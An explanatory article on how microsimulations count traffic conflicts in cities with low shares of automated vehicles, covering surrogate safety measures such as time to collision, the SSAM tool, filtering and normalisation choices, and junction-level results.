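# Traffic conflicts in cities when few vehicles are connected and automated

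## Automated vehicles in mixed city traffic, and why near misses are counted

An automated vehicle is one that a computer drives, without a human steering or braking. Such vehicles now carry passengers in several cities, where they share the streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Traffic engineers call this mixed traffic. To study its safety at levels of automation that no city has reached, they build computer models of streets and count the conflicts in them. A conflict, commonly called a near miss, is an encounter in which two road users would collide, or nearly so, if neither changed speed or direction.

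Several of these simulations show more conflicts when a small share of the traffic is automated than when none is, and fewer once the share is large. In others, conflicts fall from the start. Do conflicts really increase when few vehicles are automated? If so, what causes the increase, and does it mean that more people get hurt?

### Automation and connection

Automation concerns whether a human or a computer drives the vehicle. A connected vehicle exchanges messages with other vehicles or with traffic signals, and it can have either kind of driver. By the definition in the Maryland State Highway Administration's *What are Connected Automated Vehicles (CAV)?*, a vehicle counts as connected even if the messages only warn a human driver of a hazard ahead.

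More than two million Volkswagens are connected in this sense but not automated. According to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*, the cars send messages directly to one another and to roadside equipment, without needing mobile reception. When a car further ahead brakes hard, or the driver is about to come upon the end of a queue, a warning can appear on the dashboard, but the driver still has to brake.

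Waymo's robotaxis are automated but do not depend on a connection. According to the company, an onboard computer plans the route using data from dozens of sensors, including 29 cameras on Waymo's Jaguar cars. Waymo (2021) explained in a blog post that the cars do not need a cell signal to operate.

*Safety and Sustainable Development of Automated Driving in Mixed-Traffic Urban Areas* (2022), by researchers at Delft University of Technology, simulates a delivery service in Rotterdam that uses automated cargo vehicles. Their sensors cannot see through buildings, so at each blind corner a vehicle has to allow for a car standing just out of sight or coming out at the highest speed the lane permits. This is safe but very slow. One of several remedies the researchers tested was to let the vehicles exchange messages with other road users and with the infrastructure, making them connected as well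 as automated. BSI, the British standards body, reserves the term "connected automated vehicle" for automated vehicles with wireless equipment of this kind (*Connected automated vehicle (CAV)*, 2020). Research papers use "CAV" more loosely, so readers have to check whether the simulated vehicles exchange any messages at all.

Automation also comes in degrees, usually described with the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is switched on, though at Level 3 a human must be ready to take over. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support". A car that keeps its distance and its lane while a human supervises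 falls within these two levels, so it has driver assistance but is not an automated vehicle.

Some simulations group driver assistance with automated driving. *Multilevel crash risk assessment under autonomous vehicle integration* (Oikonomou, 2026), a doctoral thesis on the centre of Athens, groups the levels as 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5, with a more aggressive variant of the last. It therefore uses the same driving parameters for driver assistance at level 2 and automated driving at level 3.

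### What a share of 10% means on the street

The share, or penetration rate, is the percentage of vehicles in traffic that are automated (or connected, when the discussion is about connection). In the simulations, a "low" share means anything up to about 40%, and the share on real streets today is far lower.

When 10% of vehicles are automated, a queue of twenty vehicles at a red light contains two automated ones on average. If the vehicles mix at random, about one queue in eight has none. At any given moment, one human driver in ten has an automated vehicle directly ahead. The chance of following one is much higher over a whole trip because the vehicle ahead changes. A driver who follows twenty different vehicles on the way to work has an 88% chance of following at least one automated vehicle.

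When few vehicles are automated, one rarely drives directly behind another. The table gives the expected share of each follower-leader pairing, again assuming that the vehicles mix at random.

| Share automated | Automated vehicles in a queue of 20 | Human behind automated | Automated behind human | Both automated | Both human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% |
| 20% | 4 | 16% | 16% | 4% | 64% |
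| 40% | 8 | 24% | 24% | 16% | 36% |

The same arithmetic limits communication between vehicles early on, because both need the equipment. When 10% of vehicles are connected, only one pair in a hundred can exchange messages. A traffic signal can broadcast its timing to any equipped car, even if no other car is connected.

Robotaxis cluster in the districts their operators serve rather than mixing at random with other traffic, so a citywide average doesn't show how their share varies between districts. Any stated share of automated vehicles also depends on which vehicles are counted in the total. In Oikonomou's model of Athens, passenger cars make 37% of the motor trips in the morning peak, motorbikes 31%, taxis 28% and trucks the rest. If a tenth of the passenger cars there were automated and no other vehicles were, automated vehicles would make up less than 4% of all motor traffic.

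### Why researchers count conflicts

Crashes are the obvious measure of safety, but they are too rare for most purposes. In the United States, 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or about one death every 91 million miles, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that deaths and injuries are so rare that automated vehicles would have to cover millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability on these measures.

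Less severe crashes are more frequent, but they are still rare at any one place. For *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) collected three years of police-reported crashes between vehicles at five signalised junctions in Leeds. Each junction had between one and eight crashes. Two had three each, or one a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 2.92 a year. With so few crashes, a change that halved the danger at a junction could easily go unnoticed for years.

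Crash records have other weaknesses. In *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, a manual for roadside traffic observers, Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) point out that many crashes are never reported to the police, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists, and that records seldom show how a crash happened. They also object on ethical grounds that relying on crash data means waiting for people to get hurt.

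No city has traffic in which 20% or 40% of vehicles are automated, so nobody can collect crash data at those shares. Researchers instead use microsimulation, in which a computer model moves each vehicle separately according to rules for following, changing lanes and giving way. But those rules keep vehicles from colliding. When Liu and colleagues simulated their junctions with two standard rule-based models, no crashes occurred. A crash count from such a model would be zero at every share of automation, so researchers count conflicts.

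The method is older than the simulations. A team at General Motors first applied it in the late 1960s, using human observers. In 1977, researchers at a workshop in Oslo agreed on a definition that is still in use: a conflict is an observable situation in which road users come so close in space and time that there is "a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged". The method's great advantage is speed, since collecting enough crashes for a safety analysis takes years. According to Laureshyn and Várhelyi, thirty hours of watching one site gave enough serious conflicts around the year 2000. In more recent work, 75 to 80 hours, or about two working weeks, was barely enough, because roads in rich countries have become safer and conflicts rarer.

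### From encounter to crash

The method treats meetings between road users as a continuum from ordinary encounters to crashes. Most are ordinary encounters, in which one person slows a little and the other goes first. In a few the margin is thin, in fewer still someone has to brake hard or swerve, and very rarely the manoeuvre fails and they collide. In 1987 the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén drew this as a pyramid, with encounters at the base, then slight conflicts, serious conflicts and crashes, with fatal crashes at the very top.

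*Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* (Johnsson and Laureshyn, 2022) used video of motor vehicles turning right and cyclists going straight on at a Spanish junction. There were 417 encounters in one day and 142 conflicts, fairly loosely defined, in about six weeks of recording. If that day was typical, roughly one encounter in 120 became a conflict.

Estimating the number of crashes, at the tip of the pyramid, from the layers below requires knowing the pyramid's shape, which may change when the vehicles do. Suppose that with human drivers one serious conflict in ten thousand ends in a crash. If a computer brakes sooner and more reliably than a person, a smaller share of its conflicts may end in crashes, so conflicts could rise while crashes fell. A larger share could also end in crashes, for instance if the computer's braking surprised the human driver behind.

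The definition of a conflict also matters. A conflict can be defined by the moment when somebody starts to brake or swerve. It is then a stage on the way to a possible crash, and the number of crashes depends on how often the evasive action fails. A conflict can also be defined by the closest approach between two road users, measured for example by the lowest time to collision, the seconds that would remain if both kept their speed and path. An event identified this way has already ended without a crash. Johnsson and Laureshyn call the theoretical basis for predicting crashes from such events "quite shaky". They explain that nearly everyone uses them anyway because a program can pick the lowest number in a series more easily than it can decide when a driver began to react.

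How close two road users come to colliding is an incomplete measure of how serious the event is. Two cars that nearly touch in a car park may come closer to colliding than a cyclist and a fast truck, but the event with the truck is more serious. Unlike many simple counts, the Swedish technique partly accounts for this by recording the speed at which the evasive action began as well as the time left before a collision.

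So the link between conflicts and crashes has to be shown for the method and the traffic in question. Feudjio Tezong, Isaac Ndumbe and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic conflict-based crash estimation models. Overview and application across various traffic environment*, write that the acceptance of conflicts as an alternative to crash data depends on this link. There is some good evidence for it. Laureshyn and Várhelyi write that serious conflicts under the Swedish definition have a strong statistical relation to police-reported crashes, but they concede that converting one into the other is not very accurate and that there are few validation studies in general.

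Simulated conflicts need further validation, because the simulated drivers must also get into conflicts the way real drivers do. In the Leeds study, Liu and colleagues took the conflicts from a standard rule-based model at its default settings and used them to predict crashes at five junctions. The predictions were zero or statistically invalid at all five, probably because nobody had tuned the model to those junctions. The researchers also tested a model trained on over a thousand hours of real traffic. Its predictions fell within the confidence interval of the real crash rate at all five junctions when they fitted each simulation run separately, and at three of the five when they pooled the runs. The intervals are wide, so this is a lenient test, but the rule-based model still failed it. That failure matters because rule-based models are the usual tool for studying automated vehicles in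 cities.

### City streets and motorways

Driving on a motorway is simple because all the traffic on a carriageway goes the same way, nothing crosses it, and there are no signals, bus stops or pedestrians. Conflicts arise only when vehicles follow one another or change lanes.

On city streets, drivers turn through other streams of traffic, signals stop whole queues every minute or two, and buses stop in the lane. Oikonomou's model of central Athens covers 47 kilometres of road in 434 segments, which average little more than 100 metres each, with 43 bus lines and 14 trolleybus lines. Her team counted 6,912 pedestrians on video of one morning hour, at only the crossings the cameras covered. According to the Federal Highway Administration's page *About Intersection Safety*, roughly a quarter of traffic deaths and about half of traffic injuries in the United States happen at intersections.

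Results from motorways therefore cannot be applied to cities without further evidence. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which the rate of rear-end conflicts did not vary detectably with the share of automated trucks. The modelled rate stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 100 kilometres. The experiment yielded only 113 conflicts, which is few for detecting a modest effect. Of these, 100 occurred in the weaving sections, where joining and leaving vehicles cross each other's paths. Vehicles cross paths much more often in a city centre, at every corner rather than every few kilometres.

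The people at risk also differ. In the European Union in 2024, 38% of road deaths occurred in urban areas and 8% on motorways, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. Pedestrians, cyclists and riders of motorbikes, mopeds and e-scooters made up 70% of the urban deaths, mostly in crashes with cars and lorries.

Most simulations of automated vehicles count only conflicts between motor vehicles. A model may include pedestrians, so that turning cars have to wait for them, and still leave them out of the count. The Delft researchers reviewed earlier work for their Rotterdam study and found no urban simulation that combined automated vehicles, human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to assess both safety and traffic flow. The usual conflict count therefore covers cars, vans, trucks and buses, and gives little information about the risk these vehicles pose to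 pedestrians and cyclists.

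## How simulated traffic is turned into a conflict count

To count conflicts by microsimulation, researchers build a model of real streets and adjust the simulated traffic until it resembles human driving. They then replace part of the fleet with automated vehicles, run the model several times and save the path of every vehicle. A program searches those paths for pairs of vehicles that came too close. The researchers discard some of these pairs and usually divide the number left by the amount of traffic. Choices at every step affect the final number, and a few can change the result from a rise in conflicts to a fall.

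### Streets, traffic and signals

The modeller first builds the road network, often by tracing it lane by lane over an aerial photograph. They then specify the demand, which is how many vehicles enter from each direction per hour and what proportion of them turn. After that, they set the signal timings, cornering speeds and give-way rules.

These inputs are rarely complete. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) compared conflicts simulated for the morning peak at 83 signalised junctions in British Columbia with crash records. Aerial photographs were available for only 19 of the junctions, so the rest were modelled from schematic drawings. The simulations left out trucks, and also pedestrians, because there were no pedestrian counts.

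The modeller sets how long a gap drivers need to turn across other traffic. The software's suggested value of 3 seconds led to many simulated collisions, so the team raised it to 5 seconds, plus half a second for each extra lane to cross. A change like this alters the number of conflicts even when the model contains no automated vehicles.

Researchers most often simulate automated vehicles with VISSIM and Aimsun, which are commercial, and SUMO, which is open source, according to *A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks* (Sadid and Antoniou, 2024). Each simulator moves its vehicles with a car-following model, an equation that sets a vehicle's speed from its gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both. VISSIM uses Wiedemann's model, in which drivers react only once they notice a change in the gap or the speed difference. Aimsun uses Gipps's model, which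 sets each vehicle's speed so that it could still stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked. SUMO offers both models and several others, including the Krauss model and the Intelligent Driver Model.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published this model in 2000. It sets the follower's acceleration at each moment:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right] \qquad \text{with} \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

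Here $v$ is the follower's speed, $s$ is the gap from its front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the follower is than the leader. The gap the follower should have is $s^*$, which grows with the follower's speed and grows further when the follower is closing in. If the actual gap is much smaller than $s^*$, the last term in the bracket outweighs the others and the follower brakes.

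The modeller chooses six parameters:

- $v_0$ is the desired speed, which the vehicle approaches on an empty road.
- $T$ is the time gap, the seconds the follower needs to cover the distance to its leader.
- $s_0$ is the minimum gap, which remains when both vehicles stand still.
- $a$ is the greatest acceleration.
- $b$ is the comfortable deceleration. A smaller value makes the follower brake earlier for a slower leader.
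- $\delta$, usually 4, controls how acceleration tails off near the desired speed.

Depending on these values, the same equation can represent a cautious driver, an aggressive one or a computer. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026), a study of a radio attack on connected automated vehicles, used it to model four kinds of human driver on a signalised street in South Carolina. From the most cautious to the most aggressive, the average time gap fell from 2.00 to 0.81 seconds and the minimum gap from 3.01 to 1.28 metres. In steady traffic well below the desired speed, the gap settles near $s_0 + vT$. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the most cautious driver therefore keeps a gap of about 13 metres and the most aggressive about 5.

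### Tuning the humans and guessing the computers

Calibration means adjusting such parameters until the simulated traffic matches measurements of real traffic. Sadid and Antoniou calibrated their Munich model with particle swarm optimisation, a search method that tries many sets of values at once and shifts them towards the best found so far. Calibrating the settings for human drivers matters because every result for automated vehicles is a comparison with them. In the South Carolina model, baseline risk differed 13- to 18-fold between the most cautious and the most aggressive drivers, even though the number of automated vehicles stayed the same.

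Automated vehicles are harder to calibrate. Sadid and Antoniou judged the available recordings too limited, since they cover only particular places and driving situations. A European project called CoEXist derived VISSIM settings from real automated vehicles, but it used only a few recorded paths. Most researchers therefore assume how the vehicles will drive. Some assume cautious vehicles that leave long gaps and others assume assertive vehicles that leave short ones, and Sadid and Antoniou blame these assumptions for much of the disagreement about conflicts. In their own study, they used an optimisation program to find the best driving parameters for the automated vehicles. This avoids choosing a time gap arbitrarily, but it assumes that manufacturers will build vehicles that are optimal by the researchers' criteria.

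Other researchers replace the simulator's driving rule for automated vehicles altogether. Oliveira (2024), in *Assessment of connected and autonomous vehicles impacts on urban road safety*, modelled an avenue in Fortaleza, Brazil, in VISSIM and controlled the automated vehicles with an external program. The program used cooperative adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead automatically with the help of messages from other vehicles, and also received messages from the roadside. VISSIM's own model still controlled the human drivers. In such a simulation, the two groups' driving rules differ in form as well as in settings.

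### Repeated runs

The modeller now makes some share of the vehicles automated, runs the simulation, and repeats it at other shares. In each run, the program draws every vehicle's arrival time, and often its driver's traits, at random. A number called the random seed determines these draws, so changing it gives a different hour of traffic on the same streets, and reusing it reproduces the same run.

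Bello and colleagues simulated six shares from 10% to 90%, four kinds of human driver, two emergency behaviours for the automated vehicles, and conditions with and without a radio attack. They planned 960 runs, with ten seeds for each combination, and 954 finished. They compared runs with the same seed so that the random conditions matched.

Ten runs may still be too few to detect a modest effect. Suppose a junction produces an average of 50 conflicts per run, and the counts vary as they would if conflicts were independent random events. The average of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.2. A true rise of 10%, or five conflicts, would often be indistinguishable from chance. Matching the random seeds can reduce this noise, though vehicles soon take different paths once some of them follow a new driving rule.

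### Time to collision

The simulator saves the position and dimensions of every vehicle, roughly ten times a second in the format that the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* describes. From these records a program can calculate how close any two vehicles came to colliding. The most common measure is time to collision (TTC), which Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed as an objective scale for near misses. For one vehicle behind another it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

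$$TTC = \frac{s}{v_F - v_L} \qquad \text{if } v_F > v_L$$

Here $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader. If the follower is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), the leader at 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the gap between them is 8 metres, the gap closes at 6 m/s and the TTC is 8/6, or 1.33 seconds. This counts as a conflict because it is below the usual limit of 1.5 seconds.

Now take two cars 4 metres apart, both travelling at 14 m/s. Their closing speed is zero, so the formula gives no value; at constant speeds they would never meet. But if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does nothing, they collide after 1.15 seconds, which is less time than in the first example, which counts as a conflict. TTC reflects the danger only after the leader has begun to brake.

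A variant called modified TTC includes the current accelerations. It would give 1.15 seconds as soon as the braking began, but no value before then. *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis*, a study of a large set of recorded vehicle paths, found that the usefulness of the constant-speed assumption depends on the situation, particularly when vehicles follow one another. It also recommends summarising an encounter by the 15th percentile of its TTC values rather than the minimum. A single faulty measurement can make the minimum very low but affects the percentile less.

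For vehicles on crossing paths, there is no single gap to divide by. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, use a definition that covers any pair of paths: TTC is the earliest future time at which the outlines of the two vehicles would overlap. If $A_1(t)$ and $A_2(t)$ are the areas the vehicles would occupy after $t$ seconds, then

$$TTC = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : A_1(t) \text{ and } A_2(t) \text{ overlap}\,\}$$

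At a right-angled crossing and constant speeds, this becomes simple arithmetic. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances from each front bumper to the patch of road where the paths cross. Vehicle 1 arrives first. It enters the patch after $d_1/v_1$ seconds and clears it after $(d_1 + w_2 + l_1)/v_1$ seconds, where $w_2$ is the width of vehicle 2 and $l_1$ is the length of vehicle 1. If vehicle 2 arrives before the patch is clear, they collide at the moment it arrives:

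$$TTC = \frac{d_2}{v_2} \qquad \text{if} \qquad \frac{d_1}{v_1} \le \frac{d_2}{v_2} < \frac{d_1 + w_2 + l_1}{v_1}$$

Suppose vehicle 1 is 4.5 metres long and 10 metres from the patch, travelling at 10 m/s, and vehicle 2 is 1.8 metres wide. Vehicle 1 occupies the patch from 1.00 to 1.63 seconds. If vehicle 2 is 15 metres away at 12 m/s, it arrives after 1.25 seconds, while vehicle 1 is still there, so the TTC is 1.25 seconds. If vehicle 2 is 21 metres away at the same speed, it arrives after 1.75 seconds, when vehicle 1 has just left, so there is no TTC.

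The simple following formula can give wrong TTCs where paths curve or cross. Li and colleagues compared it with a three-dimensional calculation and found errors of about 20% for TTCs below 1.5 seconds and up to 300% for longer ones. An error of 20% is enough to raise a TTC of 1.33 seconds above the usual limit and remove the conflict from the count.

### Other measures of danger

Post-encroachment time (PET) covers the case in which one vehicle passes just behind another. It is the time between the first vehicle leaving a spot and the second reaching it:

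$$PET = t_{2,\text{arrives}} - t_{1,\text{leaves}}$$

In the crossing example with no TTC, the first car clears the patch at 1.63 seconds and the second arrives at 1.75, so the PET is 0.12 seconds. A PET of zero means a collision. PET uses only two observed times, so it does not require assuming constant speed, but it cannot be calculated until the encounter is over.

The deceleration needed to avoid a crash, often abbreviated DRAC, is the braking that would just bring the follower down to its leader's speed before they touch. If the leader keeps a constant speed and the follower brakes at once,

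$$DRAC = \frac{(v_F - v_L)^2}{2s}$$

For the first car-following example, the formula gives 36/16, or 2.25 m/s², which is fairly gentle. Bello and colleagues record hard braking only from 4 m/s² upwards. But the formula assumes that the follower brakes immediately. If the follower takes one second to begin braking, the gap shrinks to 2 metres and the required braking rises to 9 m/s², about the limit of tyres on a dry road. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the required braking is only 2.65 m/s². A TTC that calls for emergency braking by a human driver can therefore call for only gentle braking by an automated vehicle, which is why some researchers use a lower TTC limit for automated followers.

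Published definitions of this measure can differ by a factor of two. *Safety and Sustainable Development of Automated Driving in Mixed-Traffic Urban Areas* describes it as the difference in speed divided by the closing time. If the closing time is the TTC, the result in the example is 4.5 m/s² instead of 2.25 m/s².

None of these measures shows how bad a crash would be. For that, researchers use DeltaV, the change in velocity that a vehicle would undergo in the collision. If the vehicles move on together after impact, conservation of momentum gives

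$$\Delta V_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2 \rVert \qquad\qquad \Delta V_2 = \frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2 \rVert$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and the velocities have direction as well as size. MaxDeltaV is the larger of the two values. For cars of equal mass it is half the difference in velocity, or 3 m/s in the following example. Two equal cars that meet at right angles at 14 m/s would each undergo a change of 9.9 m/s, and head on each would undergo 14. A crossing conflict can therefore be far more dangerous than a rear-end conflict with the same TTC. Oliveira grouped rear-end conflicts by severity using TTC and MaxDeltaV together, so that a near miss at walking pace did not rank with one at full speed. MaxDeltaV has a weakness of its own, since it takes the speeds at the moment of lowest TTC and ignores any braking between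 then and the impact.

The table compares the two following examples. It assumes cars of equal mass.

| | 14 m/s behind 8 m/s, gap 8 m | Both at 14 m/s, gap 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 0.57 s | 0.29 s |
| TTC | 1.33 s | none |
| Deceleration needed | 2.25 m/s² | 0 |
| MaxDeltaV | 3 m/s | 0 |
| Conflict at a TTC limit of 1.5 s | yes | no |

### How SSAM finds conflicts

Many studies identify conflicts with the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), free software that the US government released in 2008. At each time step, SSAM projects every vehicle forward at its current speed along the path it later takes in the simulation. It then checks whether any two vehicles, represented as rectangles, would overlap within the time-to-collision (TTC) limit. If so, it shortens the projection by a tenth of a second at a time until they no longer overlap, which gives the TTC. It continues to track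 the pair and records the lowest TTC, along with the post-encroachment time (PET), which is the time between the first vehicle leaving a place and the second reaching it.

The Federal Highway Administration's user manual, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2008), gives default limits of 1.5 seconds for TTC and 5 seconds for PET. A pair enters the list only if it meets the TTC limit, and the PET limit is so long that it then excludes few pairs. SSAM would miss the crossing example with a PET of 0.12 seconds, because the two cars would never have collided at constant speeds. Bello and colleagues would count it, because they record a crossing conflict whenever one vehicle enters a three-metre square less than 2 seconds after another has left it at an angle of at least 45 degrees.

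SSAM's developers took the 1.5-second limit from earlier research, citing Hayward's paper and a 1994 simulation study by Sayed and colleagues. *Traffic Conflicts for Road User Safety Studies* reports experiments in which 1.5 seconds was a reasonable indicator of hazard. The traditional justification is human reaction time. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond has no time left to brake when the TTC is already that short. This reasoning does not apply to a computer that responds faster, and even for people the limit is a convention. Bello and colleagues use 1.5 seconds but acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which limits to use.

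SSAM also sorts conflicts by type, mostly by the angle between the two vehicles' paths. It records a rear-end conflict below 30 degrees, a lane-change conflict from 30 to 85 degrees, and a crossing conflict above 85 degrees. Lane information overrides the angle when the simulator supplies it. Two vehicles that stay in the same lane have a rear-end conflict, and two on the same stretch of road have a lane-change conflict if either changes lanes.

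According to the Federal Highway Administration's manual, the two angles came from "limited experimentation". An earlier version used 2 and 45 degrees, and it recorded many rear-end conflicts on a curved roundabout as lane changes because the vehicles pointed in slightly different directions. At ordinary junctions, a car that turns right into the path of another at 60 degrees can still appear as a lane-change conflict, although neither car changed lanes. A reported rise in lane-change conflicts may therefore come from turns at junctions.

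### Filtering, and records with a TTC of zero

Researchers usually discard some of the conflicts that the search finds. In the British Columbia study, the team removed conflicts more than about 150 metres from the junction. Oliveira kept only rear-end conflicts. Bello and colleagues require a closing speed above 2 m/s for a rear-end conflict. In a city, this rule excludes many conflicts that pose almost no danger, because cars constantly creep up to stationary cars in queues at signals. A car moving at 1 m/s towards a stationary car 1.4 metres ahead has a TTC of 1.4 seconds, which counts as a conflict under SSAM's default limit.

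The most important filter deals with records with a TTC of exactly zero, which mean that two vehicles occupied the same space. The software counts this as a crash. No vehicles collided in the Leeds simulations by Liu and colleagues, but collisions do occur in other models, usually because of a fault in the way the vehicles move. The Federal Highway Administration's team watched their simulated junctions and saw cars stop at an angle halfway through a lane change while the cars behind drove straight through them. Other overlaps occurred when vehicles ignored a rule for giving way. The program let both vehicles keep driving after they overlapped.

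To try to prevent overlaps, the team lengthened the approach roads so that vehicles could change lanes earlier, and VISSIM's maker altered the lane-changing behaviour. Overlaps still occurred, especially at busy junctions, so the team finally excluded them from the conflict count. SSAM also recorded false conflicts at bridges until version 3.0, released in 2017, because it could not distinguish a vehicle on a bridge from one passing underneath.

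Keeping the records of overlapping vehicles adds events to the count that could not happen on a street, and ranks them as the most severe. But deleting them may also remove dangerous situations that the model represents reasonably well up to the last moment, such as a driver turning into too short a gap. Deletion also removes only the complete overlaps. A faulty lane change that causes an overlap in one run can produce a TTC of 0.2 seconds in another, and that record stays in the count.

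Excluding conflicts with a TTC of zero can even reverse a trend, because lane changes and queues depend on how the automated vehicles drive. Suppose a model gives 100 conflicts with no automated vehicles, 20 of them with a TTC of zero, and 110 conflicts when 20% of vehicles are automated, 40 of them with a TTC of zero. Conflicts rise by 10% if all records are counted, but fall from 80 to 70 if the zeros are excluded. Readers cannot tell which kind of result a study is reporting unless it states how it handled these records.

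### Measuring danger with models built to avoid it

Car-following models are an awkward tool for this work, because their authors designed them to keep vehicles apart. The Delft researchers used the Krauss model for their Rotterdam simulation and describe its task as preventing collisions with the vehicle ahead. At each step it calculates the highest safe speed for the follower:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_L + \frac{s - v_L\tau}{\dfrac{v_F+v_L}{2b}+\tau}$$

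Here $\tau$ is the time gap and $b$ is now the greatest deceleration. As long as the follower obeys this limit, a little algebra shows that its TTC cannot fall below

$$\tau + \frac{v_F+v_L}{2b}$$

With a time gap of 1 second and a deceleration of 4.5 m/s², a follower at 14 m/s behind a leader at 8 m/s has a TTC of at least 3.4 seconds, so the worked example's TTC of 1.33 seconds could not develop from ordinary following. A TTC below 1.5 seconds is possible only when the two speeds average less than 2.25 m/s (8 km/h), as in a slow queue. If the modeller gives automated vehicles a time gap of 0.5 seconds, this limit doubles to 4.5 m/s and more of their encounters can count as conflicts, although the rule still prevents collisions.

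The Intelligent Driver Model produces an equally strong response. With typical settings (a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 metres, $a$ = 1.5 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s² and a desired speed of 14 m/s), the follower in the worked example would brake at 52 m/s². No car can brake that hard, and the situation requires only 2.25 m/s².

Simulated conflicts therefore arise mostly where something interrupts ordinary following, such as when a vehicle changes lanes and suddenly shortens the gap behind it, or a turning driver accepts a gap that proves too small. These situations are also dangerous on real streets, but real drivers also look at their phones, misjudge speeds and overlook cyclists, and standard models include little of this. Some modellers add such behaviour, and so choose how much danger it brings to the simulation. In Bello and colleagues' simulation, the most aggressive drivers keep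 going for up to 0.9 seconds, on average, after a signal turns red, and their setting for ignoring vehicles with priority is 40%.

The conflict count also depends on the simulator. The Federal Highway Administration's team built the same junctions in four programs and ran SSAM on each. For one junction in the morning peak, a single run gave 85 conflicts in VISSIM, 271 in Aimsun, 427 in Paramics and 2,178 in TEXAS. These totals include simulated crashes. At another junction the counts ranged only from 46 to 138, and Paramics gave the fewest. No fixed conversion factor could reconcile these results. Conflict counts can therefore be compared across shares of automation within one model, but the count in one study is almost no guide to the count in another.

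### Conflicts per run, per vehicle and per second

Even runs of the same model may contain different amounts of traffic. Cautious automated vehicles can lengthen queues, so fewer vehicles get through the junction in an hour and each spends longer there. Some researchers report the plain number of conflicts per run. Oliveira reports conflicts per 1,000 vehicles, and Bello and colleagues divide the count by vehicle-seconds, the total time that all vehicles spend in the study area.

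These choices can lead to three different answers from the same simulation. Suppose a run produces 100 conflicts with no automated vehicles and 100 when 20% of vehicles are automated, but traffic moves more slowly in the second case.

| | No automated vehicles | 20% automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per run | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Average time in the area | 60 s | 80 s | +33% |
| Conflicts per run | 100 | 100 | none |
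| Conflicts per 1,000 vehicles | 100 | 111 | +11% |
| Conflicts per 1,000 vehicle-seconds | 1.67 | 1.39 | −17% |

The rate per vehicle is the most useful for someone who has to cross the junction, because it gives the number of conflicts per trip. The rate per vehicle-second measures how often conflicts occur while vehicles are present, which helps when a run covers only part of their journeys. But it falls when vehicles simply wait longer, so a policy that causes congestion can look safer. The plain count suits a city that wants to know how many conflicts a junction produces in an hour, as long as the same number of vehicles gets through in every run.

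## What simulations of city streets find at low shares

The same automated vehicles can increase conflicts at one junction and reduce them at another. *A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Virdi, Grzybowska and colleagues, 2019) simulated four types of junction in VISSIM, replacing human drivers with automated vehicles in steps of 10%. When 20% of vehicles were automated, conflicts rose at two of the junctions and fell steeply at the other two. At 90%, conflicts fell at all four.

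| Junction | Change in conflicts at 20% automated | Change at 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Signalised junction | +22% | −48% |
| Diverging diamond interchange | +33% | −81% |
| Priority junction | −87% | −100% |
| Roundabout | −62% | −98% |

A diverging diamond interchange connects an ordinary road to a motorway. Traffic on the ordinary road crosses to the opposite side between the slip roads, so vehicles turning onto the motorway do not cut across oncoming traffic. Signals normally control both points where traffic changes sides. A priority junction has no signals, and drivers on the side road wait for a gap.

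### Junctions with and without signals

Conflicts rose at junctions with signals and fell at those without, probably because different kinds of conflict dominate at each. Signals keep most crossing streams apart but create queues, where most conflicts are between a vehicle and the one behind it. Vehicles that brake and set off differently then have to keep adjusting to one another. At a priority junction or roundabout, the typical conflict begins when a driver enters too small a gap. An automated vehicle that measures the gap correctly avoids this mistake even if every other driver is human.

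This explains the direction of the changes but not their size. At a 20% share, 64% of randomly mixed pairs are two human drivers, so eliminating every conflict that involves an automated vehicle would reduce the total by only about 36%. For the total to have fallen by 87%, at least 51 of every 64 conflicts between human drivers must also have disappeared. Either the automated vehicles made driving easier for the humans around them, or the priority junction had so few conflicts that chance had a large effect.

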